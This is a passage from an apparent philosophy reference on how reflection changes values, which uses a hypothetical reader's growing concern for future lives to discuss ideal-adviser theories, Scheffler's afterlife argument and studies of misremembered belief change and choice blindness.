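*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* orders its models by how much can change in each. In the strictest model, only the person's information can change. In the next, her prior beliefs can change too, and in the most general, so can her fundamental desires. A more general model can hardly fit the facts worse than a stricter one, so a good fit is weak evidence that Anna's desires changed. To show that they did, one would need behaviour that the stricter models can't account for.

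An explanation of a value change can be tested if it commits to an assumption in advance. Dietrich and List respond to the objection that their model can explain anything by arguing that a single firm assumption makes it testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, then her preferences can sort the options into at most eight levels (2³), however many options there are. For Anna, the useful assumptions are about what her concern depends on, because each explanation of her change gives a different answer.

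### Tests that could separate the explanations

These tests are this reference's own proposal, not an established method. Each changes one thing that Anna's concern might depend on, to see how much of the concern remains. Some of this has come up already, such as waiting for Parfit's image to fade. It helps to set out the predictions together because the result of any one test is consistent with several explanations.

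| Explanation | The imagery fades | She accepts a refutation of the argument | The long future turns out to be short | Cases she has never pictured | Trade-offs against old concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Concern stays | Stays | Old ranking returns | Extends wherever the facts matter | Same rate per life as before |
| Derivation | Stays | Goes | Goes if the length was a premise | Extends as far as the principle | Shift, and shift back if the argument fails |
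| Specification | Stays | Usually stays, but she may reconsider | Concern for each life stays | Extends as far as the new wording | Definite where there was no firm rate |
| Change in final values | Stays | Stays | Concern for each life stays | Extends to whatever she now values | A firm old rate has moved |
| Vividness | Fades | Stays while the picture does | Changes little while the picture lasts | Barely extends | Shift only while she pictures one side |

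The last column needs a way to measure the rate. Suppose P saves ten children who are alive now, and Q allows k happy people to live in five hundred years who otherwise would never exist. Both are certain to work. We can ask Anna how large k must be before she chooses Q. If she gives each future life a weight of w, relative to 1 for each child saved, she switches when wk exceeds 10, so an answer of 50 means w is 0.2. An answer of "no number would be enough" implies that w is zero, if she means it literally.

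The question states the number of lives, so learning about the billion years shouldn't affect Anna's answer. If she said 50 before she read Parfit and still says 50, but has changed her mind about extinction, she probably learned some facts. If she said 100 and now says 50, she may have reweighted. A person who derived her new view may also have changed her answer, from "no number" to 50, because she hadn't previously connected the question with her other beliefs. Unlike the others, she should return to her old answer once somebody persuades her that the connection was a mistake.

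Bad news about the future can provide the same test. Suppose scientists discovered that the Earth will be habitable for only another 500 years. At 130 million births a year, 65 billion more people could be born in that time, and extinction would be a greater loss than the 99% war only if w were above about 0.12. Anna should then return to her old ranking if her w is 0.05, but keep the new one if it is 0.2. So a return to the old ranking doesn't by itself show that she gained only facts, and it is worth measuring w first.

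A dull description is best for the unpictured cases. One might ask Anna to compare two outcomes that differ only in that the first contains two million more good lives, without mentioning a girl in a lake or a wedding under the trees. If she is indifferent to these extra people, her earlier concern probably came mostly from a picture. Or she may have specified her value in the third way, so that she wants humanity to continue but doesn't mind how many people it contains. Asking her to compare extinction with survival in equally dull terms would show which explanation is right.

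Refutation is the hardest test to carry out because Anna must actually be persuaded, and people who lose an argument often look for another with the same conclusion. A concern that began as derived may also have become final after years of habit, as in Mill's example of the miser. If it survives the refutation, we learn more about its present state than its origin.

Specification and a change in final values have almost the same row in the table. They differ in whether the person already had a definite view, so the evidence has to predate the new answer. Suppose Anna had answered the question about k several times over a few months. If she said "no number" every time and without hesitation, her w was zero, and a later answer of 50 means that she gave up a definite view. If she said 30 in March, "no number" in May and "I have no idea" in June, she probably had no definite view to give up.

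Philosophers also have a test for telling a gap in someone's values from a tie between two options. Suppose Anna can't choose between saving ten children and making forty future lives possible, and an eleventh child is then added to the first option. If she had thought the two options exactly equal, the extra child should make her choose the first. If she still can't choose, she hadn't given them equal weight. She may have given them no definite weight, or she may have a definite weight and not know what it is. Her hesitation would look the same in either case.

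Real answers are unlikely to match a single row. Anna might say "no number" before she reads Parfit and 50 afterwards. Then Frick persuades her that one of the arguments fails, and she says 80. She still says 80 a year later, when she is no longer reading the books. Her w has gone from zero to 0.2 and then to 0.125. Part of her concern was derived from the failed argument, and she lost that part when she rejected it. The rest no longer depends on that argument or on the pictures. If her original "no number" was firm, this remaining concern is a reasonable candidate for a new final value.

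## Whether a value reached by reflection was held all along

Anna used to say that no number of future lives would be enough, but she now gives each one a weight of 0.125. If her values are what she cares about, she has probably gained a new value. But some philosophers define a person's values as what she would want if she knew more and could better imagine the outcomes. By that standard, Anna may have valued future lives before she read Parfit's book, even though she felt nothing for them and would have denied that their absence was a loss.

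### Values as dispositions

In the symposium with Smith and colleagues, David Lewis gives the simplest definition of this kind, that values are roughly whatever people would value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who craves heroin but wishes he didn't does not value it. Conditions are ideal when people have the "fullest possible imaginative acquaintance" with the thing in question. Lewis admits that nobody can be sure of having imagined something as fully as a human being can, so in practice people have to try hard to imagine it and keep their conclusions tentative.

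Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), describes a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect her desires. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. A man who has avoided dogs since one frightened him as a child might lose his aversion after enough vivid reminders that most dogs are harmless.

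Peter Railton replaces the process with an adviser, who is the same person with full and vivid knowledge of her situation. In his example, Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Michael Smith also uses an adviser in his later work. In his example, a squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he isn't, and he might lose his temper if he got close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Likewise, a fully informed Anna might need no pledge to keep her giving to the future, but she could still want the real Anna to sign one.

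Brandt and Railton developed these ideas largely to explain what is good for a person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of their appeal. If a person's good had no connection with her motives, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

All of these theories allow someone to be wrong about her own values, and allow her desires to change while her values stay the same. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Similarly, if Anna would want to care about future lives once she had fully imagined them, then on Lewis's theory those lives already have value for her, even while she feels nothing for them. Imagining them fully would show her this, although it would also produce a desire she had never felt.

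But a response under special conditions doesn't always show what was there before. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live the instant anyone touches it. Anyone who touches it gets a shock, even though the wire was dead until then. In a later paper on dispositions, Lewis used cases like this to argue, roughly, that a thing has a disposition only if some property it already has would remain and help cause the response.

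In Anna's case, this means that something already in her has to produce the new desire. Perhaps her gladness when a baby is born, or her dislike of seeing promising things end early, leads her to care about future lives once she pictures them. If so, she was already disposed to value them. But if months of vivid reading would make almost anybody care about almost anything, the reading is more like Martin's device.

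It is also unclear what Anna should imagine. Lewis's test is easiest to apply to things that people can experience, such as a friendship or an illness. Anna has to compare a populated Earth with an empty one, and she cannot imagine what it is like to live on the empty Earth, because nobody would live there.

### Two books for the same reader

Suppose Anna, who hasn't yet read any population ethics, can spend the winter with one of two books. One describes a utopia in the year 3000, down to the jokes people tell at work and the songs they sing to their children. The other follows a man through an ordinary day in the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion. He listens to muzak and eats potatoes, which is how Parfit summed up such lives, and feels slightly more pleasure than pain. Both books describe their worlds accurately.

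Anna finishes the utopia convinced that it would be a terrible loss if these people never lived. If she had read the other book instead, she would have thought that adding billions of lives like the ones it describes was pointless. Both reactions could be consistent, since she might value excellent lives and be neutral about mediocre ones. But suppose that each book would affect her view of all happy lives, so that she ends the winter with w at 0.2 if she reads the utopia and at zero if she reads the other book. Lewis's theory implies that at most one of these results shows what she valued all along.

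### When vivid imagining corrupts

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard objected to Brandt's theory on the grounds that vivid thoughts can spoil good motives. An honest civil servant turns down bribes and rarely thinks about them. If he dwelt on the meals and holidays the money would buy, he might give in. On Brandt's theory his honesty would then be irrational, since he would lose it by thinking vividly about the facts. Gibbard also pointed out that vividly picturing the other diners' digestion could put someone off eating in company, though enjoying dinner with friends is hardly irrational.

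Lewis partly answers this by asking what a person would desire to desire. After an hour of thinking about luxury hotels, the civil servant might want the bribe and wish that he didn't, in which case he still values honesty. But if he thinks about the hotels for long enough, he may lose this wish too.

Either of Anna's books could affect her in this way. After months spent on the book about the utopians, she might find the lives that malaria nets save short and dull, and stop caring much about the nets. Her concern for sick children was a sound motive, and the book would have weakened it without giving her any false information. Similarly, the story of the man with the potatoes could make her despise modest lives, including those of people who are glad to be alive.

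Gibbard's examples persuade because readers already think that honesty is a good motive and greed a poor one. Brandt wanted a test that doesn't rely on such judgements. He could keep the test and accept that the civil servant has no good reason to be honest, or he could exclude corrupting thoughts. But to exclude them, he would first have to know which motives are sound. This is a serious problem in population ethics, because people who are neutral about new lives and people who accept the total view disagree about which of the two books would corrupt Anna.

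### Words, diagrams and minutes

David Velleman raised a different problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). People have to represent facts in some medium, such as words, pictures, numbers or diagrams, and the same facts can affect someone differently in each. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but it isn't clear that any one medium is ideal.

Parfit draws populations as blocks whose width is the number of people and whose height is their quality of life. Suppose the smaller population has 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 100, and the vast one has 2,000 billion people at 1. If Anna draws the first as a block 1 centimetre wide and 10 centimetres high, the second is 2 metres wide and 1 millimetre high. It has twice the area, but it looks like a line. If she writes down the totals instead, 1,000 billion and 2,000 billion, the vast population is obviously ahead. A novel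 about one member of each population would make the vast one seem far worse, and might not mention the number of people.

A reader who uses every medium still has to decide how to divide her attention between the two populations. If she gives one minute to every life, she spends 200 minutes on the vast population for each minute on the small one. If she gives equal time to both populations, each person in the small one gets 200 times as much attention as each person in the vast one. If the time she spends guides her feelings, she will lean towards the total view on the first schedule and towards caring about the average on the second. Neither schedule leaves out any facts, so the standard "vivid and complete" doesn't tell her which to choose.

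This objection is weaker when different media give the same result. Words, photographs and statistics about children with malaria all lead most people to want the children to be well. The objection is a problem for the theory mainly where people already disagree.

### Whether one adviser could appreciate every life

Railton's adviser needs to know what every option is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. Some facts about a life are available only to someone who lives it, so the adviser would have to live every life being considered. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the debate, describes the two kinds of adviser that Sobel considers: a serial adviser, who lives one life after another and remembers the earlier ones, and an adviser with amnesia, who forgets each life before starting the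 next.

The serial adviser has trouble with Anna's two books. If the adviser lives among the utopians first, she will probably find the potatoes much harder to bear than the man who has never eaten anything else. With amnesia she can experience his life as he does, but her verdicts may change from one life to the next. She may love her quiet day while she is living it and pity herself after a day in utopia. She needs a further rule to combine these verdicts, and the experiences don't supply one.

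Sobel objects that the adviser would need an enormous memory, and also that the limitations removed from the adviser "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). A person may love her home town partly because she can't live everywhere. If the adviser has lived everywhere, her attitude to the town may be weak evidence of what the person values.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar point about choices between lives that would each make someone a different person. Norlin's (1995) review explains that choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't affect anyone's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn indifference to others is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no character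 of her own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also argues that the adviser may be too different from the person she advises. For instance, the adviser needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt people's friends. If the real person has none, she may see no reason to care what this empathetic stranger wants for her. If Anna is coldly neutral about possible people, she could respond the same way to an adviser who has loved trillions of them.

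Sobel and Rosati discuss lives that one person might lead, but a further problem arises when the question is how many people should exist. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* opens by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn. For somebody who did this, extinction would cut short her own existence, and each extra happy person would give her more good years. The exercise therefore treats creating a new person as a benefit to somebody who already exists, and neutrality does not concern benefits of that kind. Anna could find the exercise moving and remain neutral about new people. If an ideal adviser reasons from such a sequence of lives, her starting point already favors the total view.

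Several replies argue that the adviser need not meet so high a standard. Gwern thinks Sobel is wrong to require a method that never errs, because any moral theory could lead someone astray in some situations. People compare lives well enough for many purposes. A commenter on the summary points out that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by baboons, and nobody has to live through both to know this. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory.

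These replies defend the theories in cases of ordinary mistakes, such as Lonnie's. They work less well in Anna's case, because she is capable of reading either book, and what she can understand afterwards may depend on where she started.

### Different procedures, different answers

Anna could read both books, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even someone who eventually takes in everything may end up with different values depending on the order. Anna might finish with w at 0.2 if she reads about the utopia first and at zero if she reads about the potatoes first, and in either case she may feel that she now sees clearly.

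Carlsmith gives the example of a novel, free of factual and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She can think of the novel as brainwashing or as a better view of life than her own, and after reading it she would choose the second description. If there is no truth about value apart from what her ideal self would want, she has to know whether her ideal self reads the novel before she can say whether it leads to the truth.

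She might try to specify the right procedure without consulting her own attitudes. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but Carlsmith doubts that it is enough. It corrects mistakes about means, such as Lonnie's about milk, but it doesn't determine how she should resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight she should give to simple principles when they clash with her judgements about cases.

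Anna could instead use whatever procedure she now trusts, but she probably has no settled view about whether to read the utopia first, and any view she has could be mistaken. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule her other concerns. If a method she trusts led her to stop caring about sick children, she could reasonably take that as evidence against the method.

Anna might then choose the procedure she would endorse after ideal reflection, but this is circular. Whichever description she read first, the utopia or the potatoes, she will say that reading it first was wise. Carlsmith notes that the victims of well-designed brainwashing would be grateful for it, so brainwashing could pass this test too.

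Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but can't leave everything to them. At some point a person has to help make her own values. He also allows that many procedures may agree on a great deal, which makes his conclusion less drastic than it sounds. If Anna came to care about future lives after either book, in any medium, and still cared once she had stopped dwelling on them, we could reasonably say she had been disposed to value them all along. If the utopia alone had this effect, its author would be partly responsible for the value. Another commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that when some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, neither life is better for her. Anna could say something similar about a populated and an empty Earth, but she would then have to give up her belief that she discovered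 which is better.

### The world without children

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) may contain the best case for revelation. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to be horrified, even though the asteroid won't shorten their own lives.

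Some of this horror would be on behalf of people who will die in the collision. Scheffler therefore turns to a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody has become infertile and no child has been born for many years. Nobody dies early, but eventually nobody is left. Scheffler thinks many activities would seem pointless there, including long-term medical research, political reform and perhaps even writing novels. People would also take less pleasure in things that don't obviously depend on the future.

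Scheffler concludes that in certain respects the arrival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. We all know that we will die, and this doesn't usually destroy our confidence that our activities are worthwhile. He thinks that knowing nobody would come after us might destroy it. If he is right, people who rarely think about future generations already rely on there being some.

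The thought experiment depends on a prediction about how people would react, and imagination can also mislead here. In comments published with the lectures, Susan Wolf suggests that people might find meaning in looking after one another as the end approached, and Harry Frankfurt doubts that music, for instance, would lose its value. Some readers may also become attached to later generations only because Scheffler's story frightened them.

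Yet people show signs of this attachment before they read the story. They plant slow-growing trees, join research projects that won't finish in their lifetimes and write down family recipes. These habits make more sense if they were already counting on successors. Anna's friends, by contrast, showed no regret before hearing any argument about deciding not to have a second child who would have been happy. On Lewis's theory, imagining the infertile world would therefore reveal an existing value more convincingly than imagining the vivid utopia does.

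It is less clear that this is a final value. People depend on oxygen without caring about oxygen for its own sake, and a researcher might need successors only so that her work isn't wasted. Scheffler thinks people's concern for their successors goes beyond this kind of dependence. He argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, and people value ways of life and traditions that can last only if new people continue them.

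Attachment to humanity's continuation also differs from valuing more happy lives. Suppose humanity will survive for another thousand years, with either one billion or ten billion people alive at any time, all with equally long and equally good lives. On the total view, the larger population is ten times as good because ten times as many people will live. The medical researcher has plenty of successors in both cases, so her attachment gives her little reason to prefer either.

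The attachment probably also weakens for more distant generations. Most people seem to need successors, but not a trillion of them. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother tells him that this is none of his business, and audiences laugh because a catastrophe billions of years away seems a poor excuse. If people valued every happy life equally regardless of when it occurred, the end of a billion-year future would be a vast loss, and nobody would think the boy ridiculous for worrying about it.

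Anna could therefore learn from the infertile world that she already cared about extinction, and still be wrong to infer that she had accepted the total view. Scheffler draws the same distinction in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), where he bases concern for the future on people's existing attachments rather than on a duty to produce as much wellbeing as possible.

### Discovering a truth about morality

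A moral realist believes that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone would want, even after ideal reflection. If it has always been true in this sense that an extra happy life makes the world better, Anna could have discovered this without having valued such lives at all beforehand.

Realism also makes it easy to explain why conditions for reflection should be ideal. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's argument about a watch. People charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery is likely to be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to charge it. Enoch thinks the same problem arises for anyone who says our reactions determine what is valuable and then insists on ideal reactions. Lewis's defenders can answer that a reaction to an option one has misunderstood isn't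 a reaction to that option. This covers Lonnie and the milk, but not some other conditions philosophers add, such as calmness or empathy.

In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith describes how much realism changes what it means to pass on a value. Lewis imagines a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country. If the father believes this, he is helping his son see what he takes to be a truth, as old birds teach young birds to fly. If he merely finds it useful for the boy to think so, he is more like a poultry-keeper who treats birds for purposes they know nothing about. A realist could likewise distinguish between giving Anna the utopia to read in order to show her something true and doing so to make her useful to a cause, even if she ends up with the same desire.

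Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism concerns how anyone could know these moral facts. Anna's feelings about possible people have causes in her upbringing, her reading and human evolution. A realist has to explain why those causes would lead her towards the truth about creating happy people. Carlsmith doesn't consider the objection conclusive, since similar puzzles arise about our knowledge of mathematics and consciousness.

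### Insight without moral truth

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, still believes in moral insight. When he changed his moral views, he was trying to follow logical arguments and deeply held intuitions about treating like cases alike. The change doesn't feel random to him, and he thinks he came to see his options more clearly. An anti-realist can say that a person is right or wrong about what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed, without supposing that everyone else would value the same things.

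Gloor compares the possible moral views to a landscape behind fog. If the fog hid a single mountain, moral realism would be true. He expects several mountains, each a complete and coherent view. Anna makes a real discovery when she learns what the average view implies about adding people to hell, but it doesn't show that she must choose the total view. There are several defensible ways to work out the idea of doing good impartially, especially in population ethics, and which of them appeals to her will depend partly on her.

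Gloor thinks it is at most partly true that people already have ideal values that open-minded reflection would reveal, as some hope. Someone who keeps gathering arguments without ever forming a conviction may never reach an answer, and more time won't change what it is like to have to decide. Even trusting a long reflection over one's present intuitions is a commitment, and he sees nothing wrong with people making it at different points. But he recommends that anyone who hasn't yet understood the options keep an open mind, so he could still criticise Anna for deciding too early if she had adopted the total view after one chapter.

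Gloor's account fits Anna's history better than discovery or invention alone, because it includes both. She could discover what neutrality implies and which considerations move her, then commit herself to one way of fitting them together. Like specification, this commitment would settle something her earlier values left open. A realist would add that she might commit herself to the wrong view. Gloor thinks that if several views are equally defensible, no further fact would make one of them wrong for everybody.

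### Whether reflection would make people agree

In his later theory, Smith argues that when people talk about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, then on his analysis nobody has the kind of reason he describes. Smith and colleagues already allow for this possibility in the 1989 symposium, since someone can accept a dispositional definition of value and deny that anything satisfies it. On a related point, David Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

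Full information doesn't guarantee agreement either. As Norlin notes, someone can require full information and still be a relativist, because two people who know everything may want different things.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If moral realism is true, people might learn what is best and not care enough to pursue it, or they might never reflect for long enough to find out. If realism is false, people with different starting intuitions and ways of reflecting could reach very different conclusions, because nothing outside their own attitudes would draw them towards the same one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people's present agreement may be a poor guide to what they would value later. Almost everyone wants health, safety and prosperity,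 which are useful for nearly any purpose, but people who have all of these could still disagree about what to do with them.

Someone who accepts the total view and someone who shares Scheffler's attachment to humanity would both make sacrifices to prevent human extinction this century. Once humanity was safe, the first would want as many happy people as resources allowed, while the second might be content with a stable population of a billion. Their agreement about extinction would therefore be weak evidence that their final values matched.

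Agreement among people who reflect could also come from what they all happened to read. To check, researchers could recruit people who had never studied population ethics and have half begin with the utopia and half with the potatoes. Everyone would then read the other book and the main arguments on each side. If a year later both halves gave similar answers to the question about saving ten children or making k future lives possible, the reading order would have mattered little. The shared answer could still reflect a bias all humans share, so it wouldn't prove realism. If the halves remained far apart, at least some participants would be wrong to think that reflection had simply uncovered a value they already held.

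## How people describe the shift and how far to trust them

Nobody has run that experiment, so most of the evidence about how reflecting on the far future affects people's values comes from their own accounts. Some say they came to believe something new, and others say they came to care about something new. Many say they only realised what they had cared about all along.

### Parfit's glass tunnel

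The best-known account of this kind is about personal identity, not population. Parfit writes in *Reasons and Persons* that his life used to seem like a glass tunnel, through which he moved faster every year towards darkness. When he stopped believing that identity is what matters, the walls disappeared. "I now live in the open air", he says. He still sees a difference between his life and other people's, but it is smaller. Other people feel closer, and his concern shifted from his own future to their lives, as described earlier.

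Taken literally, the passage describes reweighting, since Parfit presumably cared about other people before and now cares more. But the image of the vanished glass suggests that he also pictures their lives more vividly, and both shifts followed a change in his beliefs. Parfit doesn't say in the passage whether it is good for more people to exist. Someone could go through the same change, feel close to everyone alive, and still be neutral about adding more people.

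Parfit had predicted an effect like this in a 1971 paper, *Personal Identity*. He argued that mistaken beliefs about identity strengthen egoism and the fear of distant death, and that giving up those beliefs should weaken both. His later experience fits the prediction, which is slight evidence for it. But someone who expects a belief to make him less selfish may notice the times he is generous and overlook the times he isn't.

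In 2018, Shaun Nichols and colleagues looked for the same effect in more than 500 people, including Americans, Hindus, lay Buddhists and monks from Tibetan monasteries in India. The monks most firmly denied that a self persists over time, and they said this helped them cope with death. Yet they were at least as afraid of death as everyone else, and more afraid of the destruction of the self. They were also the least willing to give up some of their own lives to extend another person's. The researchers had expected the opposite. The study suggests that Parfit's reaction isn't typical, and that people can sincerely think a belief comforts them when it doesn't. It doesn't refute what Parfit says about himself, since monks may think about death more than other people do, which could sustain their fear.

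### Coming to care about future people

MacAskill says in *What We Owe the Future* that he came to longtermism slowly. As a student he volunteered at a polio rehabilitation centre in Ethiopia, and he later co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. When a colleague first gave him the arguments for taking the long-term future seriously, he dismissed them. He thought that real people had real problems, and the idea of helping unknown people in the future did not move him. But he kept thinking about the arguments. His main remaining doubt was whether anyone could do anything about the long-term future, and it weakened as he learned about events in the coming decades that might shape the rest of history.

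This account is mostly about derivation and new facts. MacAskill accepted that people matter equally whenever they live, then came to believe that there may be very many future people and that we can affect how their lives go. Someone with w at zero could take all of these steps by wanting whoever lives later to live well. MacAskill also had little feeling for future people before the change, but he doesn't say that gaining that feeling is what convinced him.

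In *Against Neutrality About Creating Happy Lives*, a 2021 essay, Carlsmith traces his objection to neutrality to a love of life and the world. He lists friends, dogs, oceans and a curb where he used to sit after school, and says the chance to be alive among such things seems precious to him. He thinks creating someone who will be happy gives that person the same chance. He explains why he rejects neutrality but not how he used to feel about it, so the essay is weak evidence of a change. If he was grateful for his life before he read philosophy, he may have derived his view from that gratitude. His list could also lead readers to imagine somebody who already exists, as the girl in the lake did for Anna.

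Broome says he came to reject neutrality but still feels that it is right. His report is the easiest to believe, since it is slightly awkward for his own argument and he had little reason to invent it. MacAskill's story of having once doubted longtermism is more useful to him, because readers who doubt it will listen more readily to a former doubter, although that doesn't make the story false.

These writers are also an unusual sample. People who read the same arguments and stayed unmoved seldom write about it, and those who changed their minds and then changed back may have moved on to other subjects. Published accounts therefore show that reflection can change people's values in this way, but not how often.

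### Changes of mind about other moral questions

Contributors to an online rationality forum have discussed whether anyone has ever been argued out of a terminal value. Their examples concern freedom, authority and the punishment of children rather than population ethics, so they are evidence of how people describe such changes, but not of how thinking about the far future affects people's values.

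One contributor used to feel that freedom was sacred and authority repulsive. He now also values hierarchy and social order, though his commitment to freedom still feels fundamental. It seems to him that legitimate moral argument changed his values, but he admits that he would say the same if he had been brainwashed. He concludes that the values he calls terminal, especially in disagreements, are often rules of thumb or signs of group loyalty. Another contributor replied that people have an incentive to call a value terminal during an argument because this protects it from criticism, and that they may then come to believe it is terminal.

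A third contributor stopped regarding one of his values as terminal when he learned a fact. He expects the reply that it was never terminal, and thinks the distinction may be little more than labeling. He says he began describing his values differently that day, but he isn't sure the values themselves changed then. The new description seems to have gradually changed them since. A fourth doesn't believe in terminal values at all, so to him every such change, even falling in love, looks like learning something.

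These contributors might have had much the same experience and described it differently because they had different theories of what a value is. The third account is the most informative because it gives different dates for the value and the description of it. Gloor gives no such dates for his sense that he came to see his options more clearly, so it is harder to check.

### Misremembering an earlier opinion

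People who say their values changed are comparing their present values with remembered ones. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on how well people remember opinions they have recently given up. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes it in detail. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children between districts to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the researchers invited some of them to discuss busing in groups. Each group had three students who agreed with one another and a fourth who secretly worked for the researchers and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side.

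The discussion made the opponents of busing much more moderate and turned most of its supporters against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check them. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered accurately. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. Nobody said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

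People also misremember their earlier beliefs after reading a text alone. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recruited 128 students who had said in a survey either that spanking is an effective way to discipline children or that it isn't. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, the students read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. Those who read a text against their own view were more likely to change their beliefs, and students tended to remember their original beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been. Wolfe and Williams chose this topic partly because they expected students without children not to be strongly committed to either side, so someone who has held a firm view for years might remember it better.

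The size of such an error could matter a great deal for Anna. Suppose her w has risen from zero to 0.125, but she remembers the old weight as halfway between the two, at 0.0625. She will then believe that it used to take 160 future lives to outweigh ten living children, and that it now takes 80. She will think she has given more weight to a value she already held, when she has in fact gained a new final value.

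Anna's statement "I saw what I had always cared about" is therefore weak evidence that she always cared about it. The students who turned against busing also said they had always held their new view, but their original answers showed otherwise. "My values changed" deserves a little more trust, because people who say it have noticed a difference that memory tends to hide.

But memory can also exaggerate a difference. Wolfe and Williams describe the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people infer their past attitudes from their present ones and an assumption about how much they have changed. Most assume they have stayed the same, but those who expect to have changed can overestimate the change. Michael Conway and Ross showed this in 1984 with a study-skills course that didn't improve students' grades. Students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them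 at the time, which made the course look like a success.

Something similar seems to have happened after the 2024 American presidential election. According to *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Kamala Harris voters remembered their predictions as more optimistic than they had been, and Donald Trump voters remembered theirs as more pessimistic. The paper's suggested explanation, still untested, is that the false memories made better sense of how the voters felt afterwards. If Anna's friends all tell stories about how a book transformed them, she may come to remember her earlier self as more indifferent to the future than she was.

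### Defending an answer one never gave

Even if Anna misremembers her old view, the reasons she gives for her present one might seem deeply held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people can tell their own moral answers from the opposite ones. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

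The survey was on a clipboard. When participants folded the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

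Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Three judges who didn't know the original answers then rated the recorded explanations. Counting only cases where all three agreed, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. These people hadn't been indifferent, since the researchers left out neutral answers and the average missed reversal moved the rating by 4.4 points. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

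Psychologists call this choice blindness. People can explain a position fluently a few minutes after stating the opposite one, so Anna's fluent account of why she cares about future people doesn't show that she has cared about them for long or that these reasons convinced her. The same goes for an account of why her values had to change.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that the participants had no real opinions, because it would mean that about half the Swedish population had no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Many participants may instead have seen something in both sides and not settled how to weigh them, as Anna might before she specifies her value. If so, the experiment shows that people can feel they have a settled view before they have one, but not that they have no values.

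Arguing for a position can also help bring people to believe it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same kind of trick on 140 people's answers about politics. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. A week later both groups had moved towards the altered answers, but those who had given arguments had moved considerably further. This supports the forum contributor's view that describing his values differently had gradually changed them. Similarly, telling her friends what she has always cared about may lead Anna to care about it from then on, even if she didn't before.

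Choice blindness doesn't always erase the original answer. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment in which people rated how sympathetic they found others, and researchers altered some of the ratings. Participants later gave the altered rating as their own in only 2.7% of the manipulated trials. They remembered their original ratings exactly about 46% of the time, whether or not the researchers had altered them. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports a more worrying result from a study in which people answered questions about a short film and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers. When people failed to notice a change, they later shifted their answer in its direction 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

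The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the film figure leaves out changes that participants noticed. Remembering a rating is also a different task from remembering a film. Together the experiments suggest that Anna may still be able to recall her old view after she has started to defend a new one, but that she shouldn't rely on being able to.

### Why the argument gets the credit

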